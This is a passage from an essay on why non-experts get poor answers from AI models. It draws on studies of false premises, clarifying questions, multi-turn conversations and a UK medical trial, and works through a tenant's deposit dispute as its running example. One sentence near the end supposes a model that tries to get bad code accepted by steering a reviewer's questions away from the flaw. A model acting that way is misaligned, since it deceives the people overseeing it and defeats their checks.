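A language model removes much of the vocabulary problem. It can recognise that "the money I paid when I moved in" is probably a security deposit, so the tenant does not have to guess the legal term. But people who know a subject still write to AI models differently from people who don't. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Siyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,198 questions put to an AI assistant for a customer-data platform. Experts wrote slightly longer sentences than intermediate users (11.0 words against 9.7) and used almost twice as many of the platform's technical terms.

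The same researchers then gave users of the platform a timed exam in which they could consult the assistant. They asked participants not to copy the exam questions into it, so most had to put the problems in their own words. On questions where they consulted the assistant, novices got 49.2% right and experts 68.3%. A second version of the assistant adjusted its answers to the user's expertise, for example by giving novices plainer explanations and step-by-step directions. With that version, novices got 56.0% right and experts 74.2%, so the gap hardly changed.

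That experiment had only five novices and four experts, so the exact figures mean little. It also could not show whether the experts asked better questions, made better use of the same answers, or ruled out more of the wrong options using what they already knew.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger sample, a million conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, its own responses. When these estimates were averaged by country and US state, places with higher averages for prompts also tended to have higher averages for responses. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Appel and colleagues took this to suggest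 that how people prompt a model determines how effective it can be.

The correlation concerns how hard the responses are to read, not whether they are right, so it does not support so strong a conclusion. "He missed the deadline, so he has to return the $900" is easy to read and probably correct, while a learned discussion of wear and tear would score higher on reading difficulty and mislead the tenant.

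The subject of a conversation can also produce the correlation, even if wording has no effect. In the same data, software requests and their responses both needed 13.8 years of schooling to understand, while requests about managing everyday life needed 9.1 years and their responses 9.4. Suppose that software questions and answers always need 14 years and everyday ones always need 9. In a region where 80% of conversations are about software and the rest are about everyday life, prompts and responses would both average 13 years. In a region where only 20% are about software, both would average 10. The regional averages for prompts and responses would match perfectly, yet no user in either region would get a better answer by rewording a question. Claude also made both sets of estimates, so any tendency to rate certain subjects as more advanced would raise both figures together.

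Appel and colleagues also measured success, again by Claude's own assessment, but it did not follow the same pattern. Across countries, Claude succeeded less often where prompts needed more schooling, perhaps because better-educated people attempt harder tasks. Across US states, it succeeded more often, but that relationship was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for other factors, including income and the type of use. To find out whether better wording causes more accurate answers, researchers would have to randomly assign different wordings to questions with known answers and compare the results.

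Anthropic's next report (2026) gave more direct evidence by comparing users rather than regions. It found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Some of this difference arose because they brought different tasks. Among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after further controls for the model, the type of use and the country.

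These users may have learned to word their requests better, as Anthropic suggests. But people who sign up early may already be better informed, and those who got poor results may have left and so be missing from the data. Even when both are valuing companies, a long-standing user may know more about the subject than a newcomer. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and it could easily count a confident wrong answer as a success if neither it nor the user had noticed the mistake. Even if wording explained the whole difference, the effect would average only a few points, though that average across all tasks could hide a much larger effect on the few questions where wording decides the answer.

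### Closed and leading questions

A closed question limits the answer to yes or no, or a short list of options. "Can he keep all of the $900, or only part of it?" is closed, and both options allow the landlord to keep something. The correct answer, that he has probably lost the right to any of it, is neither option. A model can still give that answer, but it has to reject the choice the tenant offered.

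Closed questions can be useful too. A tenant who already suspects there is a time limit can ask, "Did the landlord send the list within the legal time limit?" and check the answer by counting days. Without such a suspicion, a non-expert does better to start with an open question, such as "What decides whether he can keep the money?", and ask closed ones after learning which facts matter.

A leading question, like the tenant's about the scuffed walls, favours one answer. The tenant could have given the same information without the hint by writing, "The walls were scuffed when I left. Does that affect what the landlord can deduct?" The scuffs belong in the question because they are relevant, but the tenant's guess about their legal effect does not. The tenant can remove that guess without knowing any housing law.

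### Questions that assume something false

A question can also assume something that isn't true, which linguists call a false presupposition. "How much of the $900 may he keep for repainting?" assumes that the landlord may keep some of it. If he may keep none, any amount above zero is a wrong answer, and the model has to correct the question before answering it. A leading question doesn't need this correction, because the model can answer it directly and truthfully with "no". False presuppositions are also harder for the user to remove, because a tenant can see that they have included a guess but doesn't regard a false assumption as one.

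In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models deal with such questions from cancer patients and their families. Three cancer doctors first rated answers to 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation, without knowing who had written the answers. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for the licensed social workers who had answered on the website. But the doctors noticed that the models often answered a question without correcting a mistake in it.

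In one example, someone writes that their 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma and that her companions say there will be no treatment, and asks what to expect. The model gives sympathetic advice about palliative and hospice care but does not mention that doctors can treat lymphoma even at an advanced stage, and sometimes cure it. A relative who checked the palliative care advice could find it all sound, just as the tenant could confirm the rule on damage.

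To study the problem on a larger scale, Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer treatment. They had three models write questions that assumed the myths were true, three per myth, and then answer them. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it fully corrected the false assumption, 0 if it did so partly or unclearly, and −1 if it missed the assumption. The researchers kept only questions whose answers scored −1 and balanced the types of question. Doctors then checked 888 of them and approved 585, which became the benchmark.

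The table shows how often each model missed the assumption while the researchers were collecting questions, and how often it fully corrected one in the finished benchmark. The percentages in the second column are calculated on the assumption that each model wrote all 2,982 of its questions.

| Model | Its own questions on which it missed the assumption | Benchmark questions it fully corrected |
|---|---|---|
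| GPT-4o | 868 (29%) | 5.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 429 (14%) | 19.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 393 (13%) | 27.2% |

Gemini's 27.2% was the best result of any model tested, but the benchmark contains only questions that at least one model had already failed. The figure therefore doesn't mean that models miss nearly three-quarters of all false assumptions, though people often quote such figures that way. In the larger pool, the three models missed the assumption completely in 13% to 29% of cases. Even those rates may not match what happens with real patients, because the researchers had used earlier failures as examples to make the questions harder, and doctors had not yet removed flawed questions. The rates are still high for questions whose answers could lead someone to forgo treatment.

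A system in which several models played doctors and discussed the question did worse than any of them, correcting 2.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its designers built it for exam problems and clinical decisions, where the question contains the necessary facts. Extra discussion helps little if all the models accept the same premise.

### Whether better models need less careful wording

Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are best read as a record of early 2025. One could reasonably object that careful wording is a temporary need, like quotation marks in a search engine. A model with more knowledge and better reading comprehension should be able to work out what a user needs even when the question is clumsy or misleading.

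The objection is probably right about many faults of wording. To correct the question about lymphoma, a model needs only general medical knowledge, which it can learn in training. It can also learn what it needs to correct a tenant who believes that landlords may always charge for scuffed walls. Developers can train models to look for false assumptions like these.

But increasing a model's knowledge does not automatically provide such training. GPT-4-Turbo gave the best answers to the CancerCare questions, but it corrected 15.4% of false assumptions on the benchmark. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected considerably more, although the doctors had rated its CancerCare answers lower. A model may have the information that lymphoma is often treatable but leave it out because the user asked about something else.

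Correcting users too readily is also a problem. Every question in the benchmark contains a false assumption, so a model that challenged everything would score perfectly and be exasperating to use. The doctors rejected some questions in which the patient was already having surgery and the supposed correction was that surgery was not the only option. The patient's own doctors had chosen surgery, presumably for reasons the question did not mention, so a model that disputed the choice would have been second-guessing them without the details of the case.

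The doctors rejected other questions for leaving out essential information. In one, the supposed correction was that surgery was the main treatment. The question did not give the patient's age, which affects whether surgery is suitable, so the doctors could not tell whether the patient was mistaken. More medical knowledge would not have made up for the missing age.

A stronger model is in the same position when a tenant asks, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" It can fix the phrasing, but it cannot tell from those words where the flat is or when the list arrived. Suppose 100 tenants in New York City type this question. Seventy of their landlords missed the deadline, and the other 30 met it and had good grounds for their deductions. If the model gives every tenant the same yes or no, it can be right for at most 70 of them. In general, if a share *p* of the people who type the same words need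 one answer and the rest need the opposite, a model that gives them all the same definite answer can be right no more often than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, however capable it is.

The limit applies only to facts that the model can't get any other way. If the tenant lets it read their email, it can find the landlord's list and the date on it. A record of an earlier conversation may also show that the tenant lives in New York. With this kind of access, the tenant can put less into the question, but the model still has to identify the date as relevant and search for it.

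Users can also get their own facts wrong. If the tenant misremembers and writes that the list came on 11 June, the model will conclude that the landlord met the deadline. That false assumption is harder to correct than the one about lymphoma, because training can't teach the model when a particular email arrived. People may leave facts out more often than they misstate them. Users in a medical trial failed to mention some of their symptoms to a model.

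A model can avoid the limit on yes-or-no answers by giving a conditional answer, such as that the landlord has probably lost the right to the money if the flat is in New York City and he sent the list more than 14 days after the tenant left. This works well when one or two facts are missing, and the tenant learns which facts matter. But it soon becomes unwieldy, because *n* missing facts that could each go either way may create up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases, or 32 for five facts. The tenant would have to find the right case, when the model could have asked for the address and the dates instead.

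## Letting the answerer question the asker

Librarians who get a vague request usually ask the reader something before they start looking. They call this short conversation the *reference interview*, and use it to find out what the reader needs, which may differ from what the reader asked for. An AI model can also ask the user *clarifying questions* before or while it answers. This shifts some of the work of asking a good question from the non-expert to the model, so a poor first question does less harm. The user still has to judge whether the answer is right.

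### Taylor's levels and filters

Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) is still the best-known account of the reference interview. It describes four levels that a question goes through before it reaches the librarian. Suppose the New York tenant takes the $900 dispute to a library instead of an AI model.

At the first level, the *visceral need*, a person has a vague dissatisfaction that they cannot put into words. The tenant reads the landlord's email and feels that something is wrong. At the second level, the *conscious need*, they can describe the problem, but in a rambling way. The tenant says that the walls were scuffed but the paint was old, that the landlord took three weeks to send his list, and that they need the money for their next deposit. At the third level, the *formalized need*, they can ask a clear question, such as whether a landlord may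 charge for repainting. At the fourth, the *compromised need*, they recast the question to suit what they think the library holds, and ask for a book on wear and tear in rented flats.

The tenant mentions the landlord's delay in the rambling version but left it out of the two tidier ones because it did not seem to matter. Taylor thought a librarian's skill lay in working back from the compromised question to the formalized need, and if possible to the conscious need. That should be especially useful to non-experts, who can't tell which facts are relevant and so are likely to leave out some that are.

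Taylor also listed five kinds of information that librarians gather in the interview, which he called filters. The table applies them to the tenant.

| Filter | What the librarian might ask | What the reply changes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "What is the dispute about?" | The search narrows from renting in general to deductions from deposits. |
| Objective and motivation | "What do you hope to do with the information?" | The tenant wants the money back, so the rules on returning deposits matter more than a book on wear and tear. |
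| Personal background | "Have you dealt with housing law before?" | The tenant has not, so a plain guide should come with the statute. |
| Fit with the library's files | "Where was the flat?" | Housing law differs by state, so the librarian can go to New York's statutes. |
| Acceptable answers | "Is the section of the law enough, or do you need a sample letter?" | The librarian knows when to stop looking. |

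Most of the librarians Taylor interviewed thought it critical to learn the reader's purpose. He wrote that readers often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it. One reader asked only whether a certain place existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents.

The interview still takes domain knowledge, but the answerer can supply it. None of the five filters covers deadlines, so a librarian who doesn't know that states set time limits may never ask when the list arrived. In one of Taylor's examples, an engineer wanted something on "contact terminals", and the librarian had enough practical experience in radio engineering to find out which kind by suggesting one type after another.

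Taylor's evidence was thin for such an influential paper. Tyckoson (2015), in an anniversary essay also titled *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, calls Taylor's paper the most cited journal article in library science, based on Web of Science data. Taylor taped unstructured interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians and information specialists. In his fuller report, *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries* (1967), he thanks ten specialists by name, apparently his interviewees, at organisations such as Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation. He also had about 20 undergraduates write accounts of their own searches.

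Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, objects that Taylor did not explain how he chose these people or analysed what they told him. She also points out that the four levels did not come from this research. They appear in an earlier paper of Taylor's, which credits them partly to another author. Tyckoson nevertheless describes the levels as a result of the interviews. They are a plausible description of how questions form, but Taylor did not test them.

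Taylor also left out public and academic librarians, partly because specialist librarians served "highly motivated and critical people" who had some idea what would count as an answer. A tenant with no legal training may have less idea, so the questioning that worked for engineers may not be enough for the tenant.

### Asking about the situation

In *Anomalous States of Knowledge as a Basis for Information Retrieval* (1980), the information scientist Nicholas Belkin drew on Taylor to explain why people struggle to state what they need. A person in an *anomalous state of knowledge* recognises a gap in what they know about a problem but cannot specify what would fill it. Conventional search systems require them to specify this, so Belkin proposed that systems start instead from the person's description of the problem. The tenant could not have requested "the time limit for itemised statements",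 but could easily have described what had happened since they moved out.

Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney developed a similar idea into a technique librarians could learn. In *Neutral Questioning* (1986), they advised librarians to ask neutral questions about the situation that prompted the request ("What happened that got you stopped?"), the gap in the person's understanding ("What are you trying to understand?") and how the person hopes to use the answer ("How are you planning to use this information?").

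"Do you want the rules on damage?" is a closed question, so the tenant has to choose among the librarian's guesses. "What would you like to know about deposits?" is open, but the tenant has to name the need to answer it, which they find difficult. The tenant can answer "What happened?" by telling a story, without any domain knowledge. The story would probably include the three-week wait, and a librarian or model with information about the deadline could pick it out.

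### The 55 percent rule

Librarians who interview users may still give wrong answers. From the late 1960s, researchers tested library staff by having people pose as ordinary users and ask questions whose answers the researchers already knew. They called this unobtrusive testing because the staff did not know they were being tested. In 1986, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure summed up the results as the "55 percent rule", meaning that staff answered only about 55% of such questions correctly.

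That figure is a poor estimate of how often librarians are right in general. The testers mostly asked short factual questions, while many real users bring a broader problem. The percentage also depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose, as Andrew Hubbertz argued in *The Design and Interpretation of Unobtrusive Evaluations* (2005). Suppose a test has ten easy questions that every library gets right and ten hard ones that only a tenth of libraries get right, for an average score of 55%. If the researchers swap five of the hard questions for easy ones, the same libraries average 77.5%.

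Tests like these are better for comparing libraries that face the same questions. But even allowing for the criticism, people who consulted a trained professional with good sources at hand sometimes got a wrong answer, and an ordinary user, unlike the testers, would not have known it was wrong.

### Whether AI models ask

Many AI models have tended to answer ambiguous questions without asking what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised well over half of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, they nearly always did so without seeking clarification. Anthropic's Claude models sought it most often, but for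 at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them seek clarification even less.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the 5% may not hold for current ones. The instruction to answer probably discouraged questions too, and for trivia a model can often serve the user better by covering every version of *Annie* than by asking which one they mean. Most models labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so they may have been worse at recognising ambiguity than their scores suggest.

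A clarifying question can help a lot when one missing fact decides the answer. In the previous section's example, a model that gave all 100 tenants the same yes-or-no answer could be right for at most 70 of them. If it asked each tenant when they left and when the list arrived, it could in principle be right for all 100.

Clarifying questions help less when the model doesn't know the answer anyway. In Su and Cardie's study, models without the Wikipedia passages correctly answered about 54% of the clear questions and 46% of the ambiguous ones. This gap suggests that clearing up the ambiguity would have fixed a minority of the errors on the ambiguous questions, though the estimate is rough because the two groups contained different questions.

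Models can ask about the user as well as the subject. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge a user's expertise from the same query five times, and its judgment often changed between runs. The queries were exam questions with no real user behind them, so there was no right answer. But real users' expertise is also hard to judge from a query, since anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. Cao and Huang then built a system that questions the user first. It asked an average of 1.2 questions and judged expertise nearly three times as accurately.

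That system gathers the same kind of information as Taylor's third filter, the reader's background. This information helps a model explain things at the right level, which may make the answer easier to check but does not make it more accurate.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

An interview spreads the facts over several messages, and models handle that worse than one complete message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by splitting complete instructions into separate facts. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets the fact about melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because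 eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Another model played the user and revealed at most one fact per message. If the model being tested asked a clarifying question, the simulated user could reply with the relevant fact. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction in one message. When the researchers listed the facts in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording the instruction explains little of the drop.

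The models lost more consistency than ability. Their best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The scoring was also generous. According to the version published in 2026, it counted only the best answer in each conversation, so a model could make several attempts.

Laban and colleagues traced the drop partly to models that answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers. That is a reason to interview the user properly before answering, as a librarian would, rather than skip the interview.

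Restating the facts recovered part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when it received the facts one at a time. Its score rose to 76.6 when a final message repeated all the facts, but only to 65.3 when every message repeated the earlier ones.

Newer models still show the drop. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested these models. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) applied the same method to five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and xAI's Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may lose less.

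Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause its failures. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply but the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. The earlier replies hurt in some conversations and helped in others, so deleting them all is not a reliable fix.

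The size of the drop depends on the task. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, studied ten models that answered factual questions using document search. Spreading the clues over several messages lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average when the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message.

All these experiments used simulated users, who may have made the problem look worse than it is. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes much of the drop to passive simulated users who don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting their messages to make the intent explicit recovered much of the loss. Real users would correct some assumptions, but only the ones they recognised as wrong. The tenant would object if the model assumed the flat was in California,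 but might not notice if it assumed the list had arrived in time. Laban suspects losses in real use could be even larger, because real users also change their minds.

For now, a user can let the model ask its questions and then start a new conversation with all the facts in one message. According to The Decoder, the researchers recommend having the model summarize the facts for that message when a conversation goes wrong. The tenant should read the summary before using it, because a summary that left out the dates would bring back the original problem.

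### An interview built as a tree of decisions

Zhou and colleagues designed a more structured interview, called Scalable Interactive Oversight, for people who want an AI model to build them a website. It takes place before the model writes any code, when a misunderstanding is still easy to fix.

The user starts with a single request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system turns this into a tree of decisions with five main branches: product overview, core functions, requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience design. Each branch divides into smaller topics, down to concrete details such as what a page should display.

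The system then works through these small topics one at a time. It mostly asks closed questions, in which the user picks an option or ranks several. Users can also answer "don't care" if a matter doesn't concern them or "don't know" if they don't understand it, and the system adapts its questions.

After each topic, the system condenses the answers into a short statement of the user's preferences and adds it to a running record. It uses this record to revise the rest of the tree, so an early choice can add, change or remove later questions. When no topics remain, a model writes a requirements document from the record.

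In one session about a university website, the user ranked easy access to internal systems among the top three aims. The finished document required a single login for all the systems. The user had stated a preference in plain terms, and the model supplied the technical requirement to meet it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the design on 37 real websites. For each one, they wrote a detailed requirements document that represented what the user wanted and was hidden from the system. The score is the share of those requirements that the system's own document met, as judged by an AI model. The table compares the structured interview with a free conversation and with no interview, where a coding tool wrote the document from the one-line request.

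| Model writing the document | No interview | Free conversation | Structured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The structured interview scored highest with all three models. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a gain of 54%, Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554 with the structured interview. But free conversation had lowered Gemini's score below that of the one-line request, and the structured interview's gain over that request was only 19%. For Claude it was less than 4%. Free conversation lowered Claude's score too, so having the model ask questions does not always help.

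The overall scores are also less precise than they look. With GPT-5, the structured interview beat free conversation by 0.167 overall, but by no more than 0.128 in any of the document's five parts. An ordinary average of five gains cannot be larger than all of them. If the five parts count equally, Gemini's gain over free conversation is about 31% rather than 54%.

The AI model DeepSeek-R1 played the user in all these comparisons and could answer from the full target document. The test measured how well the system drew out preferences that the user had but hadn't stated, so the results reveal little about users who have no preference because they have never thought about the matter. On a sample of 272 choices, the simulated user agreed with human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. Those rates are fairly close, but a simulated user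 that matches people on single choices may not match them over a whole conversation. In a medical trial, simulated patients failed to predict how real users would do.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a small human test, with one hired non-expert and ten cases. The documents came closer to the target as the person answered more questions, and the person reported that the system allowed detailed control. The researchers did not compare these results with free conversation or with no interview, so the test does not show how much the structure helped a real user.

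### Who chooses the questions

Whoever chooses the questions decides what the conversation is about. One librarian Taylor interviewed compared interviewing a reader to a game of chess, and Taylor added that only the librarian knows the rules. Another told him, "We redefine the problem to match the search strategy." A librarian who does this usually means to help, but a reader who doesn't know the subject cannot tell whether the redefined problem leaves out something important.

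The one human in Zhou and colleagues' study gave up some control in this way. In a session about a tool for monitoring website speed, the system asked how sensitive the alerts should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover. The person answered "recommended" to the first two questions, so the record of the user's preferences contained the model's suggestions. The finished document left out two features that were in the target, a way for other programs to use the tool and a command-line version, and none of the three questions would have brought up either one.

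Training can further narrow what the model asks about. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to interview users by penalising it whenever a simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the documents' score slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, presumably because the model wasted fewer questions. But people may answer "don't care" because they don't see why a question matters. A tenant might do so when asked whether the flat is rent-stabilised, and a model trained this way would learn to stop asking.

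Asking the model "What should I be asking?" has the same weakness. If the model has overlooked the deadline, it may suggest asking whether the scuffs go beyond normal wear, how old the paint was and whether $900 is a fair price. It could then answer all three accurately, and the tenant would feel well prepared without ever learning about the deadline. Following these suggestions is not verification, because they come from the model the tenant is supposed to be checking.

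The interview can still make verification easier. When a model asks, "On what date did the landlord send the list?", the tenant learns that the date may matter and can look in the statute for a time limit. The model's final answer is also easier to check, because it covers one flat and one set of dates instead of many possible cases.

Making answers easier to check only helps if people check them. One of Taylor's librarians described giving chemists and engineers conflicting measurements from different papers, hoping they would work out which to trust. The librarian guessed that 1% did so. Some took the first number, some averaged them all, and some chose the one that best fitted their own. They were working in their own field, so a tenant who has just answered a series of sensible questions may be even less inclined to check.

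In an earlier invented example, 30 of 100 tenants got a wrong answer because they left out the dates, and none of them caught it. Suppose the model now asks about the dates, and only 10 tenants get a wrong answer, all because of another fact the model did not ask about. If the tenants treat the model's questions as a complete list, they will not look for that fact, and all 10 will be misled. That is much better than 30, but only because the model gave fewer wrong answers, since the tenants' checks still caught none of the errors.

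To improve the checks as well, the tenant needs a list of relevant facts that does not come from the model, such as a court's guide to deposits. If the guide mentions a deadline and the model never asked about dates, the tenant has reason to doubt the answer. Someone overseeing a model on new research may have no such guide. If the model is also trying to get bad code accepted, it can ask the reviewer thoughtful questions about speed and style but none about where the random numbers came from.

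## Where a correct answer is lost between model and user

The 100 tenants in the earlier example were invented, as was the number who missed a wrong answer, but a medical trial has measured something close to both of the tenant's tasks with real people. Researchers gave members of the public an AI model that could usually name a patient's likely condition. They counted how often the model named one in conversation and how often the person included one in their final answer, and found that many correct answers were lost at each step.

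### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial they ran with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each patient might have, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

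Participants read up to two scenarios as though they were the patient. For each, they chose what to do on a five-point scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three each used a different AI model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. A list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' key, even if others were wrong.

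When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group did so in 47%, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users, which implies a rate of about 33.5% for all the AI users combined. People with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine, even though the chatbot could have given nearly all of them a correct answer.

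The models were much less accurate at deciding what the patient should do. Alone, they chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using them. The AI users did not differ significantly from the control group, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no clear difference in choosing what to do.

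### Splitting the loss into two stages

A correct answer can be lost before or after the model gives it. To distinguish these cases, Bean and colleagues checked how often a relevant condition came up anywhere in the conversation. The table adds the share of correct answers retained at each stage, calculated from their figures. The last two rows of figures are upper limits because 34.5% is an upper limit for all three groups.

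| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Share surviving the first stage | 69% | 68% | 81% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Share surviving the second stage | under 53% | under 52% | under 48% |

For GPT-4o, the calculation is 0.947 × 0.694 × 0.525 ≈ 0.345. Out of 100 users, about 95 could have got a relevant condition from the model if it had been given the whole scenario. About 66 saw one in their conversation, and at most 34 named one at the end. GPT-4o's users therefore lost about 29 correct answers during the conversation and at least 31 between the conversation and their final answer. With Command R+, the second loss was at least twice the first.

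The second-stage figure is approximate because users could name a relevant condition that the model never mentioned. If 20% of the GPT-4o users whose conversations contained no relevant condition named one from their own knowledge, they would account for about 7 of the 34 correct final answers per 100 users (0.343 × 0.20 ≈ 0.07). Only 27 or 28 of the 66 users who saw a relevant condition would have kept it, or 42% rather than 53%.

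The first-stage figure is also approximate because the researchers explicitly asked the models for relevant conditions when testing them alone, whereas a participant might ask only whether to go to hospital. A model could answer that well without naming a condition, so some of the first loss may not come from missing symptoms. Some of the second loss may come from how people filled in the form, since a participant who had noticed three plausible conditions might write down only the one they based their decision on.

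Even so, the split gives a rough idea of what better questions could have achieved. If GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition in conversation as often as it did alone, and users had still kept about half of those conditions, about 50% of users would have answered correctly (0.947 × 0.525), barely above the control group's 47%. If users had instead kept every relevant condition that GPT-4o did mention, 66% would have answered correctly with the same questions. Better questions could have helped more than this calculation suggests, because a fuller description might also have led the model to give a clearer answer that was easier to keep.

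### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message did not contain enough information to identify the condition. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. The sample is small, so the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be from about a third to 70%.

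In one conversation about gallstones, the participant left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which would have pointed towards gallstones. The participant could have copied the whole scenario from the screen into the chat. But the scenarios also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and habits, so that participants would have to work out what mattered, as real patients do. They were much like the tenant who saw no reason to mention the dates.

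The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* also reports that users often did not know what information the model needed. Some narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

### What the models got wrong

The model also contributed to the first loss. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Their messages were very similar, but only the second said the headache had come on suddenly.

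A sudden onset is an important warning sign, so it was reasonable for the model to respond more urgently when told of one. But the first message was already alarming, because the same symptoms can indicate meningitis, which is also an emergency. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. The model reassured the user instead, and someone who did not know that the onset mattered would have had no reason to doubt the advice.

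In two other conversations, the models focused on one term in the user's message ("Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" in the other) that was not central to the case. In two more, they first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user gave more details. Although all the participants lived in the UK, one model recommended calling part of a US telephone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

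*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the trial's failures stemmed from how developers train models, not simply from patients describing their symptoms poorly. Models learn to continue the text they are given, which does not teach them to detect what is missing from it. This explanation fits the headache case, but the trial did not test it. It also cannot account for the second loss, where the correct condition was already on the user's screen.

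### Choosing among the suggestions

On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct.

Per 100 conversations, the models suggested 221 conditions, of which about 75 were correct. Users' final lists contained 133 conditions, of which about 51 were correct. If users had picked 133 of the models' suggestions at random, about 45 would have been correct. Their judgment therefore gained them about six correct conditions, and some of those may have come from their own knowledge rather than from the model.

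Because the scoring did not penalise wrong answers, users would have scored far higher, 66% to 73% depending on the model, if they had copied down every condition the model mentioned. This would have helped a real patient much less, because two-thirds of the list would be wrong and the patient would still have to decide which condition to act on.

Participants tended to be more confident about the urgency of a case when they had judged it correctly. But two of them treated the model like a person when explaining their choices, and one said it "seemed pretty confident". GPT-4o's users named relevant conditions less often than the control group but were more willing to recommend AI models for medical purposes, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a medical chatbot works.

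A few users handled the model's mistakes well. In a conversation about kidney-stone pain, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user redirected it and reached the right answer. Another participant seems to have deliberately held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. This test needed only facts the participant already had.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

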